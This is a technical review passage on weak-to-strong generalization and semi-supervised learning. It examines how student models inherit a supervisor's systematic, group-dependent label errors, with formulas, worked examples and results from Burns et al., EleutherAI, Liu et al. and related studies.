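In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few true labels, labels a larger set of examples itself and then learns from both. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how much each group gains from this. Their *benefit ratio* is the PGR formula applied to one group at a time, where the supervisor is the model trained only on the few true labels. A negative ratio means the group would have been better off without the extra labels.

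They also derived a rough formula for it. Let a group have N examples, N_L of them with true labels, and let e be the share of wrong labels after the model has labelled the rest. The estimated benefit ratio is then 1 − e/Δ, where

Δ = √(2 ln(4/δ)) · (1/√N_L − 1/√N)

represents the value of the extra data, and δ is the accepted risk that the underlying error bounds fail. With 100 true labels, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Δ is about 0.27. The group gains if fewer than 27% of its labels are wrong and loses if more are. The formula compares upper bounds rather than actual errors, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

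In Zhu, Luo and Liu's experiments, classes on which the model was already accurate gained more, even when every class had the same number of examples. Differences in starting error rate can therefore produce unequal gains even when groups are the same size. They also trained a model to detect toxic online comments from 400 true labels, and grouped the comments by toxicity and by the race they mentioned. The benefit ratio ranged from 29% for non-toxic comments that mentioned white people to −14% for non-toxic comments that mentioned Latinos, and three of the eight groups had negative ratios. When they balanced the groups and doubled the number of true labels, all eight ratios were positive, between 4% and 25%.

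### Do these results apply to stronger students?

None of these distillation and semi-supervised experiments used a clearly stronger student, and they measured harm in different ways. *Teacher's pet* mostly compares the distilled student with one trained on true labels, which is the ceiling model in weak-to-strong terms. A student trained on weak labels normally falls short of its ceiling, so falling short here does not show that the student would do worse than its supervisor. The student-teacher comparison on the CIFAR-100 classes is more relevant because it implies a negative PGR on the classes the teacher handled worst.

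Distillation usually includes some true labels in training. The 18-layer student on Waterbirds had true labels for every image, with a tenth of the total weight, and still lost nearly nine points on its worst group. A weak-to-strong student trains without true labels, which is a reason to expect it to have more trouble with inherited errors.

However, limited capacity probably explains part of the harm, and a stronger student would not have that limitation. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) distilled language and image models of several sizes and found that students usually relied more on spurious features than their teachers did. The difference shrank when the two models were closer in size. With the smallest student, a larger teacher sometimes made the problem worse. In one comparison, the student's gap between ordinary test examples and examples where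 the shortcut fails grew from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Some students also answered correctly where their teachers were wrong.

The semi-supervised results come from models trained on their own labels, so the student, unlike a strong one, had no knowledge that its supervisor lacked. Liu and colleagues analyse stronger students and find that, given enough weak labels, the student always improves on its supervisor's overall performance if the minority fraction is the same in the supervisor's training data and the unlabelled data. As the two fractions diverge, the gain shrinks and may disappear.

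The gradient and neighbourhood arguments apply to students of any size, because they depend on the labels and on which inputs the student treats as similar. But greater capacity, like pretraining, could make the student treat those inputs as more or less similar.

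## What happens when accuracy is held fixed and only the type of error changes?

In theory, two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students if the student can represent one supervisor's errors but not the other's. Testing this on real models requires changing where the errors fall while keeping their number fixed. Burns and colleagues were the first to make this comparison directly for weak-to-strong training.

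### Errors made from the student's own features

Their simplest version used SciQ, a set of science questions, each paired with a proposed answer that a model must judge right or wrong. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its features, the numbers it computes internally. The student was a linear classifier on all of these features. Each supervisor was a linear classifier on only the first k, so a smaller k gave a weaker supervisor. The supervisors trained on 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 examples for the student.

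The student could reproduce any of these supervisors exactly by giving zero weight to the features the supervisor lacked, and it came fairly close. Its accuracy was little better than the supervisor's, and it agreed with the supervisor on many more test examples than the supervisor got right, so it must have copied some of the mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the student had limited training data and a light penalty on large weights.

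For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels, as expected when errors average out. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

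All three results fit the projection argument, since the student's features could express the biased errors but not most of the random ones.

The third result also shows how PGR can mislead. Suppose a biased supervisor is right 85% of the time, and 20% of its labels are then flipped at random. The labels are right 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71% of the time. A student that removes the flips but keeps the bias is right 85% of the time. With a ceiling of 95%, its PGR is (85 − 71)/(95 − 71) = 0.58, although it has corrected none of the systematic errors.

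### Six kinds of error at the same rate

The second experiment fine-tuned whole language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues compared the weak model's own labels with five artificial sets. They made each artificial set by flipping true labels until the error rate matched the weak model's:

| Set of labels | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | The ones the weak model gets wrong |
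| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompts | The examples with the most characters |
| Shortest prompts | The examples with the fewest characters |
| Strong model unsure | The examples on which the ceiling model is least confident |
| Strong model confidently right | The examples on which the ceiling model is most confident and correct |

PGR differed widely between these sets of labels, and the students generally did better when the errors were harder to imitate. The comparison is imperfect because the weak model's labels are class probabilities, while the artificial ones are simply right or wrong. A probability near one half gives the student information about the weak model's uncertainty that a flipped label does not.

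They also tracked how often the student agreed with its supervisor during training. With the weak model's labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the longest prompts were mislabelled, students learned the errors much faster. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout, because they learned the task without learning the errors.

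Flipping the labels on the longest prompts comes closest to a group-dependent error. If the weak model is right 70% of the time, the longest 30% of prompts form a minority group in which every label is wrong, and all other labels are right. This differs from the bird example, where a student can match the background supervisor while ignoring the bird. To match the labels on long prompts, the student has to work out the right answer and then reverse it.

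A linear student with one feature for the answer, y, and one for the length could not learn the reversal. If the classes are balanced and unrelated to length, its best fit is 0.4y, which gives the right answer on every example. Fine-tuned networks can combine features, and they learned the reversal quickly. They would probably learn a background rule at least as easily, since it is simpler, but this experiment did not include one.

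The weak model's errors were slower to learn, but they still did damage. Across the language tasks, stopping training at the checkpoint with the best true accuracy raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training. It also beat stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels by 10 points. Under symmetric noise the two stopping rules would choose the same checkpoint, apart from chance, so a gap this large suggests that the weak model's errors are systematic. (Part of the gap may come from picking the best of many noisy test scores.)

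On chat preferences, students with much weaker supervisors started to lose accuracy well before they had seen all the training examples once. They could not have been memorizing labels they had yet to see, so they were learning a pattern in the errors that carried over to new examples. Consistent with this, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends, based on error bounds, that the strong model avoid excessive training on weak labels.

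### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this copying by letting the student's own answers count as part of its training target. With CE for cross-entropy, their *auxiliary confidence loss* is

(1 − α) · CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α · CE(student's prediction, student's own answer).

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding threshold varies so that half of each batch comes out as 1, which suits tasks with two balanced classes. The loss is equivalent to ordinary training on a single mixed target,

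(1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its answer. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.65, and the student loses some confidence but keeps its answer.

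The weight α started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore began to learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers had much influence.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mostly on examples the supervisor got wrong.

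A little algebra shows how much copying these agreement figures imply. In a task with two classes, let e be the supervisor's error rate and c the share of its errors that the student copies. Then

student's accuracy − agreement with supervisor = e(1 − 2c).

Examples that the supervisor labels correctly contribute equally to the student's accuracy and to its agreement with the supervisor, so any difference between the two comes from the examples the supervisor labels incorrectly. Agreement is lower than accuracy exactly when the student copies fewer than half of those errors. Burns and colleagues observed this in a few of the settings where the confidence loss worked best.

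The confidence loss strengthens the student's current prediction, whether or not it is correct. If a student learns to recognise gulls before it learns the supervisor's background rule, the loss can help it keep recognising them, but if it learns the background rule first, its prediction matches the wrong label and the loss reinforces the mistake. We should therefore expect the loss to help only when the core feature is more salient to the student than the supervisor's shortcut. None of the tests on language tasks isolated this condition.

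### Writing the weak label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues also made imitation as easy as possible. They ended every prompt with a sentence that presents the weak model's verdict on the answer as the speaker's view and then asks for the student's opinion, so a student could match its training labels by reading one word.

| | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, weak label in prompt |
|---|---|---|
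| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Ordinary training recovered essentially nothing. The confidence loss recovered a noticeable part of the gap on several tasks but very little on average.

The labels had the same errors on the same examples, and the students were the same models with the same knowledge as before. But the students now had a feature equal to the weak label, like the student in the two-feature example that represents the background as well as the bird. Here too, the students' knowledge of the right answers did not keep them from learning the errors once an easier feature explained the labels completely.

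This is an extreme case, since real inputs don't explicitly mark the supervisor's mistakes. But when the background determines the supervisor's label, a student that represents backgrounds well can predict those mistakes from the background.

### Why did larger students copy fewer errors?

In the same work, larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which seems to point the other way. They did so even though they had more capacity to fit the errors and their training rewarded fitting them. The trend appeared in language tasks, chess and chat preferences.

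In a two-class task, part of this finding is true by definition, because a student that doesn't copy an error gives the right answer, so a more accurate student will usually have copied fewer errors. Surprisingly, though, extra capacity did not cancel this advantage. In chess, there are many possible moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's wrong move and still miss the best one. Agreement fell as students grew, but for a given supervisor PGR fell too.

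Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited training data. They cite similar findings in distillation, where students often fail to match their teachers despite having enough capacity.

How hard the errors are for a student to learn probably depends on what causes them. A small language model may misjudge a science question because its representation of the question is muddled. A larger model that represents the question clearly has no existing feature that corresponds to this confusion, but it does have features for the length of a prompt, the background of a photograph or a verdict written at the end of the text. This would explain why students learned the weak model's errors slowly, the errors on long prompts quickly and the verdict in the prompt almost perfectly.

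The research group EleutherAI offers a compatible explanation in terms of prior beliefs. The weak model's heuristics match more of the training labels than the truth does, but the pretrained student starts with a stronger prior for the truth. With a limited number of examples, that prior can outweigh the evidence from the labels. A shortcut that is also highly salient to the student, however, would have a strong prior of its own.

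Small models also use simple shortcuts, so their errors are likely to be a mixture, and an average over all the errors can hide what happens to one group. In a hypothetical case, a supervisor makes 30 errors per hundred examples, 25 from scattered confusions and 5 from a shortcut. A small student copies 60% of both kinds, or 18 errors. A large student copies only 5 of the scattered errors but all 5 from the shortcut. The share of errors copied falls from 60% to 33%, but the error rate in the group affected by the shortcut rises from 60% to 100%. The finding about larger students is compatible with this case because it doesn't separate errors by cause.

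Burns and colleagues warn that their own results may be too optimistic for a related reason. Their students had not been pretrained to imitate small models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text. A student could then easily use a person's likely judgement, much like the verdict in the prompt, and might reproduce human mistakes instead of giving its own best answer. The experiments also stop at GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so they can't show whether the trend with size has continued.

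### A replication with open models

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. On four others, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999.

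In the replication, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither reported significance test was convincing (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only 1.3% of the time. The two reported tests, which account for the size of each gain or loss, probably gave weaker results because the loss helped a little on most datasets and did more harm on a few. The replication also included several variants of the loss, so a high count for one of them is weaker evidence. In the original work, the loss had little effect at about these model sizes, so the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the large gains with GPT-4.

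Other attempts to make the student rely more on its pretraining, such as relabeling the training data with the student and training a fresh copy on the result, did not consistently help. Results also varied widely between datasets. EleutherAI concluded that anyone using weak-to-strong training needs a more reliable source of truth to check whether it worked. EleutherAI didn't vary the type of error, so its replication supports the basic effect but doesn't test the six-way comparison.

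### BERT and rule-based labels

Earlier work on BERT, an older pretrained model, had suggested that results from random label errors don't carry over to realistic ones. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to classify news articles by topic. On an English dataset with four topics, accuracy fell by only about 10% when 70% of the labels were wrong at random. On a dataset in Hausa, a West African language, it fell by up to 35% when about 50% of the labels had realistic errors.

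The Hausa errors came from simple rules. One rule used a list of African countries and capitals to find articles about Africa. An article that mentions Nairobi in passing gets the wrong label for a reason that BERT can easily detect. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues checked whether the training loss could separate right labels from wrong ones when they stopped training. The loss separated them with an AUC above 0.9 when the errors were random flips. It was much less successful with the rule-based labels, which suggests that BERT was learning right and wrong labels at similar speeds. Four methods designed for noisy labels improved accuracy on the rule-based data by less than 1.5 points.

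The English and Hausa datasets differ in more than the type of error. The English one had 108,000 training examples, while the Hausa one had 2,045, mostly short headlines in a language with less pretraining data. Random flips would also have lowered accuracy on the Hausa dataset, because by the square law for symmetric noise, 2,045 labels with a 50% error rate and five classes are equivalent to only about 280 correct ones. Some of the 35% loss must therefore come from the small dataset, but it's impossible to tell how much.

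Human errors seem to cause similar trouble. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) built sets of realistic errors from datasets that record who gave each label. Each set combines all the labels on which randomly chosen annotators disagreed with the final verdict, adding one annotator at a time until the error rate reaches a target. Models stayed accurate at high rates of random or class-dependent noise, but this robustness did not extend to the human errors, which were correlated with the text.

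### Newer comparisons at equal error rates

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full test, with several kinds of error at the same accuracy and a clearly stronger student, but several meet some of these conditions.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, matched the rates in medical imaging. Their labeller was BiomedCLIP, a model with 400 million parameters trained on pairs of medical images and captions. They compared its labels with true labels flipped at random at the same nominal rate. The students were much smaller image networks, which also received between 10 and 1,000 true labels. The AUC ranges across these budgets were:

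| Task | BiomedCLIP's errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour in tissue sample, 27.2% wrong | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses, 20.5% wrong | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels, 28.3% wrong | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

The tissue samples provide the cleanest test, because the labeller and the student had the same two classes. BiomedCLIP's AUC there was about 0.84, and students trained on 50,000 of its labels hardly improved on it. Students trained on labels with the same number of random errors did much better. For the skin lesions, BiomedCLIP's labels recorded only whether a lesion was malignant, whereas the random errors were added to the full eight-way diagnoses. Part of the gap between the two groups of students on skin lesions therefore comes from the missing detail in BiomedCLIP's labels.

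On the X-rays, random errors did more harm. Most of the 15 findings are rare, so flipping 28.3% of the labels makes most of the positive labels false. For a finding present in 2% of patients, about 95% of them are false. A student with unlimited labels could still recover, but these students had only 5,000 weak ones. BiomedCLIP's labels indicated only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, which is at least correlated with most of the findings. Random errors are easier to correct in principle, but they can do more harm when data is limited and classes are rare.

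These students were far smaller than their labeller, which makes the experiment closer to ordinary distillation. On the tissue samples, the largest of six student designs had 11 times as many parameters as the smallest, but all six levelled off between 0.841 and 0.865. Size alone didn't help them reject the labeller's errors. A student stronger than the labeller might behave differently.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested a less realistic kind of structured error on Laya, a pretrained model that chooses among listed options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Flipping 20% of its 2,818 training labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while flipping the same number to the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. These errors depend only on the class and their rate is well below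 one half, so the student could correct them with enough data.

One would expect this difference when data is limited. On a question with 12 options, 20% random flips leave the right label 78 percentage points ahead of each wrong one. If every flip goes to the same wrong label, the lead shrinks to 60 points, and by the square law the student needs about 1.7 times as many labels. Each result comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at the test questions, which may exaggerate the gap. But a simple word-counting classifier showed the same pattern over three runs, with losses of 6.9 and 10.1 points.

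*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained small networks to handle numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained them on their own answers to longer and longer problems. The networks still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the correct answers. At comparable accuracy, however, their own answers were worse training data than randomly corrupted ones. A model can easily imitate its own mistakes because it already makes them.

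The type of error also affects how often the student repeats it. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used a large language model's labels to train a smaller student to mark names in text and identify the type of thing each one refers to. On test data, the large model had also made an error in about 80% of the places where the student missed a name or marked only part of it, and in 55% of the places where the student gave a name the wrong type. These shares depend partly on how often the large model made each type of error, so they are only a rough measure of copying.

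The most relevant evidence about stronger students is correlational. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar a supervisor's mistakes were to those of the strong model before weak-to-strong training. Students gained less when the mistakes were more similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, since a wider gap tends to mean more different mistakes and also leaves more room for improvement. After controlling for the gap, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

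## How do students fare on image benchmarks with a spurious background or attribute?

A supervisor's errors on a minority group depend on its training data, and what a student learns from those errors depends on the data the supervisor labels for it. Liu and colleagues separately varied the minority group's share of these two sets of data, first in a mathematical model and then on four image datasets.

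### A supervisor that entangles bird and background

The task in the model is to predict a number from a d-dimensional core feature, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². A separate group feature measures how typical an input is. It averages zero in the majority and a nonzero value in the minority, and varies randomly within each group.

The supervisor and the student share the core feature. Each also has copies of this feature multiplied by measurements of typicality, and these products encode the background. In the bird example, y = ±1 is the type of bird and a = ±1 is the background, so t = y·a is +1 when the background is typical for the bird. Then y·t = y²·a = a, so a model with both y and y·t represents the background as well as the bird.

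The supervisor uses p_T − 1 measurements of typicality and the student uses p_S − 1, where p_S ≤ p_T. With the core feature included, the supervisor fits p_T·d weights and the student fits p_S·d.

The true answer depends only on the core feature, so the correct weight on every product is zero. Both models can represent that rule. The supervisor gives the products some weight only because it learns from a limited number of noisy labels. Liu and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels it would learn the true rule exactly. It would then make no errors on the minority, even if the minority made up only 5% of its training data. The background supervisor, which ignores the bird, would mislabel the whole minority however many labels it had.

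In *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei distinguishes two reasons a student might surpass its supervisor. The student may have knowledge the supervisor lacks, or it may use the same knowledge more efficiently. This model covers only the second reason.

### The two error formulas

Let n be the number of true labels that train the supervisor and N the number of weak labels that train the student. The minority fractions in these two sets are η_ℓ and η_u, and η_t is the fraction in the test data, so η_t = 0.5 means a balanced test. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the supervisor's squared error is

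σ²(d/n) · [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)²D].

The factor outside the bracket is the error from learning d weights from n noisy labels. Inside the bracket, p_T is the number of sets of d weights the supervisor fits. The second term is the error from testing on a different mix of groups than in training. D is the squared distance between the two groups' centres, as the supervisor measures them, divided by the within-group variance.

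The student's error is

σ²(d/n) · [p_T∧S + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖²/σ_ξ² + (d/N)(p_T − p_T∧S)(p_S + (η_t − η_u)²‖μ_S‖²/σ_ξ²)].

Here μ_T and μ_S are the minority's average typicality as measured by the supervisor and the student, and σ_ξ² is the variance within a group, so D = ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ². The matrix Ξ describes how much the two models' measurements overlap. The first term, p_T∧S, replaces the supervisor's p_T and equals 1 when the measurements don't overlap and p_S when the supervisor's include all of the student's. The second term is the penalty for mismatched groups, and the third goes to zero as the number of weak labels grows.

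If the measurements do not overlap (Ξ = 0) and weak labels are unlimited, the bracket is 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)²D. By the projection argument, the student can't copy the supervisor's mistaken weights on the products. The student treats every input as if it had the average typicality of the unlabelled data. A fitted line is most reliable near the centre of the data used to fit it, so the supervisor's labels are most useful on average when the unlabelled data have the same centre as the supervisor's training data.

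### When does the formula predict failure?

Liu and colleagues give an example with η_ℓ = 0.4, η_u = 0.1, a balanced test and no overlap. The supervisor's bracket is p_T + (0.5 − 0.4)²D = p_T + 0.01D. The student's is at least 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)²D = 1 + 0.09D. The student is therefore worse whenever 0.08D > p_T − 1, which is to say

D > 12.5(p_T − 1).

With one measurement of typicality, p_T is 2, and the groups' centres must be more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

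However, the formula gives inconsistent errors in this example. A balanced test set is half majority and half minority, so its error must be the average of the two groups' errors. For this supervisor, the formula's second term is 0.16D on the majority and 0.36D on the minority, which average 0.26D, but it is only 0.01D on the balanced test set. The discrepancy comes from the derivation. If a share η of inputs has a group feature centred on μ and the rest have one centred on zero, the feature's average square contains ημ², but the derivation uses η²μ². In effect, the formula describes a single cloud of inputs centred between the two groups.

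The calculation is easy to redo for a true mixture of two groups. The supervisor's bracket becomes

p_T − 1 + [1 + (η_ℓ² + η_t(1 − 2η_ℓ))D] / [1 + η_ℓ(1 − η_ℓ)D],

and for a student whose measurements cannot tell the groups apart, the bracket is

1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)²D / [1 + η_ℓ(1 − η_ℓ)D].

With p_T = 2 and D = 20, the example looks like this:

| Value of the bracket | Published formula | Mixture of two groups |
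|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, majority | 5.2 | 1.72 |
| Supervisor, minority | 9.2 | 2.41 |
| Supervisor, balanced test | 2.2 | 2.07 |
| Student, balanced test | 2.8 | 1.31 |

The student now does better than its supervisor at any separation, because its bracket can't exceed 1.375 and the supervisor's can't fall below 2. This is therefore no longer an example of failure.

The more general prediction still holds, because the student's error still grows with (η_u − η_ℓ)². If the supervisor's training data had a 5% minority, moving from unlabelled data with a 5% minority to balanced data would raise the student's bracket from 1 to about 3.1. The supervisor's bracket would stay at 6.2, so the student would still gain, but by less.

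The correction also implies that a student can learn the supervisor's group errors even when the two models' measurements don't overlap, because the two networks may detect an unusual background through unrelated cues that still identify the same group. In the example, a student with a perfect cue of its own would have a bracket of 1.55 on the majority and 2.24 on the minority. The published formula implies instead that, without overlap and with enough weak labels, the student would be equally accurate on both groups.

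### Four datasets and five pretrained networks

Liu and colleagues then tested the prediction on image classification. In each dataset, a feature that does not determine the label almost always goes with it:

| Dataset | Usual pairing | Original training images | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land | 4,795 | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young with female, old with male | 19,200 | 0.5% |
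| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object, each on a background from its own class | 4,050 | 0% |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 4,000 | 5% |

They built BG-COCO from one collection of animal photographs and another of scenes. They also made balanced training and test sets for every dataset. ImageNet-9 has no natural minority group, so they gave each object a random background in its "balanced" version and reported only average accuracy.

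The supervisors and students came from five pretrained image networks: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. Liu and colleagues froze each network and trained only a classifier on its features. In each pair, the network that was more accurate on the dataset counted as the stronger, so CLIP supervised DINOv2 on Waterbirds but was its student on BFFHQ.

Each supervisor trained on either balanced data or data with the original minority share. The unlabelled data varied in minority share but always had the same total number of images. The gain is the student's accuracy on the balanced test minus the supervisor's.

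With a balanced supervisor, more minority images in the unlabelled data usually increased the gain. With a biased supervisor, they usually reduced it:

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose gain rose | Biased supervisor: pairs whose gain fell |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ, average accuracy | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
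| BFFHQ, worst group | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO, average accuracy | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO, worst group | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9, average accuracy | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

When a biased supervisor labelled data with the original minority share, the student's average gain across the ten pairs was positive on all four datasets. The pairs share five networks, so they are not ten independent tests.

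The result for biased supervisors is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations, but that remedy depends on correct labels. When a biased supervisor labels the images, the student may gain less from a balanced set than from the original mix. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when the data distribution shifted, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left students even less accurate than their supervisors.

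### Mismatch, or simply more wrong labels?

Liu and colleagues attribute both patterns to the gap between η_ℓ and η_u, as their formula predicts. A simpler explanation is that a biased supervisor is often wrong about minority images, so adding more of them adds more wrong labels. A balanced supervisor makes fewer of these errors, and its minority labels give the student useful evidence against the background rule.

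The supervisor from the earlier sections mislabels 2% of the majority and 60% of the minority. About 5% of its labels are wrong if the minority makes up 5% of the unlabelled data, and 31% are wrong if the two groups are balanced. The supervisor is the same in both cases, and so is its accuracy on a balanced test.

More wrong labels would not matter to a student that learned each group separately from unlimited data. They do matter to a student with a penalty on large weights. In the earlier two-feature example, with s² = 10 and λ = 0.5, the bird is the more salient feature, and such a student learns the following from this supervisor:

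| Unlabelled data | Student's prediction | Minority images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% minority | 0.68y + 0.20a | all right |
| 50% minority | 0.36y + 0.39a | all wrong |

When there are few minority images, wrong labels are too rare to stop the student from relying on the feature that is easiest to use. When there are many, the background predicts the labels well enough that the student relies on it slightly more than on that feature. The simpler explanation accounts for the experimental pattern without the mismatch formula, and it also applies to supervisors whose errors do not come from limited data.

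The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the supervisors' training data were either balanced or as unbalanced as the original. The best match between η_ℓ and η_u was therefore always at or near one end of the range tested. A supervisor trained on data with a 25% minority would be more informative. The mismatch theory predicts that the gain would usually peak when the unlabelled data also have a minority of about 25%. The simpler explanation predicts that the gain would keep rising beyond that point if the supervisor labelled most minority images correctly.

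Liu and colleagues did see such a peak in simulations of their own model. With η_ℓ = 0.1, the best η_u was also 0.1 when the student's features barely separated the groups, but 0.34 when they separated the groups as strongly as the supervisor's did. These simulations can't show whether real supervisors behave like the model.

The model is least convincing for ImageNet-9. In the model, a supervisor can learn the true rule even from data with no minority examples, because typicality varies within the majority without affecting the answer. A supervisor that has only seen fish on fish backgrounds may have no similar evidence that the background is irrelevant.

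### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, Enhanced-W2S, that needs no group labels. They first train the student on the weak labels as usual. They then train it again, with a different loss, on the supervisor's labels for only the unlabelled examples the student is most confident about.

That loss is *generalized cross-entropy*, which Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed for data with label errors. If the student gives the weak label a probability P, the loss is

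(1 − P^q)/q,

where q is a number above 0 and at most 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log P. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − P.

The new loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by P^q, where P is the probability the student gives to the example's label. This greatly reduces the influence of labels with low P. With q = 0.7, an example keeps 93% of its gradient when P is 0.9, but only 4% when P is 0.01.

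At q = 1, symmetric noise does no harm in theory. The losses for all K possible labels then add up to K − 1 whatever the student predicts, so labels spread evenly over the classes add the same amount to every student's loss and don't change which student has the lowest loss. But training becomes slow. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu found that a network trained with this loss on correct labels reached only 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while with cross-entropy it exceeded that level in seven. They therefore recommend values of q between 0 and 1.

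Their theory assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and group-dependent errors break this assumption. A student that has learned the background rule assigns a high probability to the label "landbird" for a gull in a forest. Generalized cross-entropy would then preserve the wrong label's influence on training and reduce the influence of correct labels on similar pictures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found this loss amplifies bias in models trained on correctly labelled data with a spurious correlation. They argue that its role is different here because the student trains only on a confident subset of weak labels.

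### How much did it help?

Liu and colleagues tested the remedy in two settings: a balanced supervisor labelling data with the original minority share, and a biased supervisor labelling balanced data. They included only the 35 pairs in which the same network was stronger throughout, which gave 70 comparisons. Average accuracy improved in 67 of them. The three failures all involved MAE and a biased supervisor, and the largest drop was 3.5%.

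Across both settings, worst-group accuracy rose by 21.14% on Waterbirds, 3.81% on BFFHQ and 7.73% on BG-COCO. These are relative improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 50% to 66% would count as 32%. The two settings contributed unequally:

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: average / worst group | Biased supervisor: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.32% / 10.12% | 7.72% / 32.15% |
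| BFFHQ | 5.52% / 4.06% | 3.12% / 3.57% |
| BG-COCO | 10.51% / 11.76% | 4.50% / 3.71% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.23% / – | 11.23% / – |

The large overall figure for Waterbirds comes mainly from the biased supervisors. On the other two datasets with a worst group, the remedy helped that group less when the supervisor was biased.

Liu and colleagues also removed each part of the remedy in turn. With a biased supervisor on Waterbirds, using all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.58 percentage points, and going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.39. Selecting confident examples mattered more than changing the loss on all four datasets when the supervisor was biased. With a balanced supervisor, the two parts mattered about equally.

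### Are the minority's labels corrected or avoided?

The second round of training still uses the supervisor's labels, so the remedy doesn't correct any of them. Liu and colleagues plotted the student's confidence for two pairs of networks on each of three datasets, with a biased supervisor and balanced data. The examples on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and both the supervisor and the student had nearly always classified them correctly. Selecting these examples therefore avoids the minority group's wrong labels by discarding most of that group. It must also discard most of the images on which the student's prediction already differed from the supervisor's label.

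Liu and colleagues see this as support for their theory, since dropping minority images brings η_u closer to η_ℓ. The result fits the simpler explanation just as well, because dropping those images also removes most of the wrong labels.

Discarding a group can improve accuracy on that group if the student's own features favour the right rule. In the two-feature example, removing the whole minority from the balanced data changes the student's prediction from 0.36y + 0.39a to about 0.83y + 0.08a, which is right on every minority image. If the background were the more salient feature, the same step would leave the student wrong on every minority image.

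Some of the gains must come from handling ordinary label errors better, because discarding minority images can't explain them all. In one of the ImageNet-9 settings, the unlabelled data contained no minority images, and the remedy still improved average accuracy by 12.23%.

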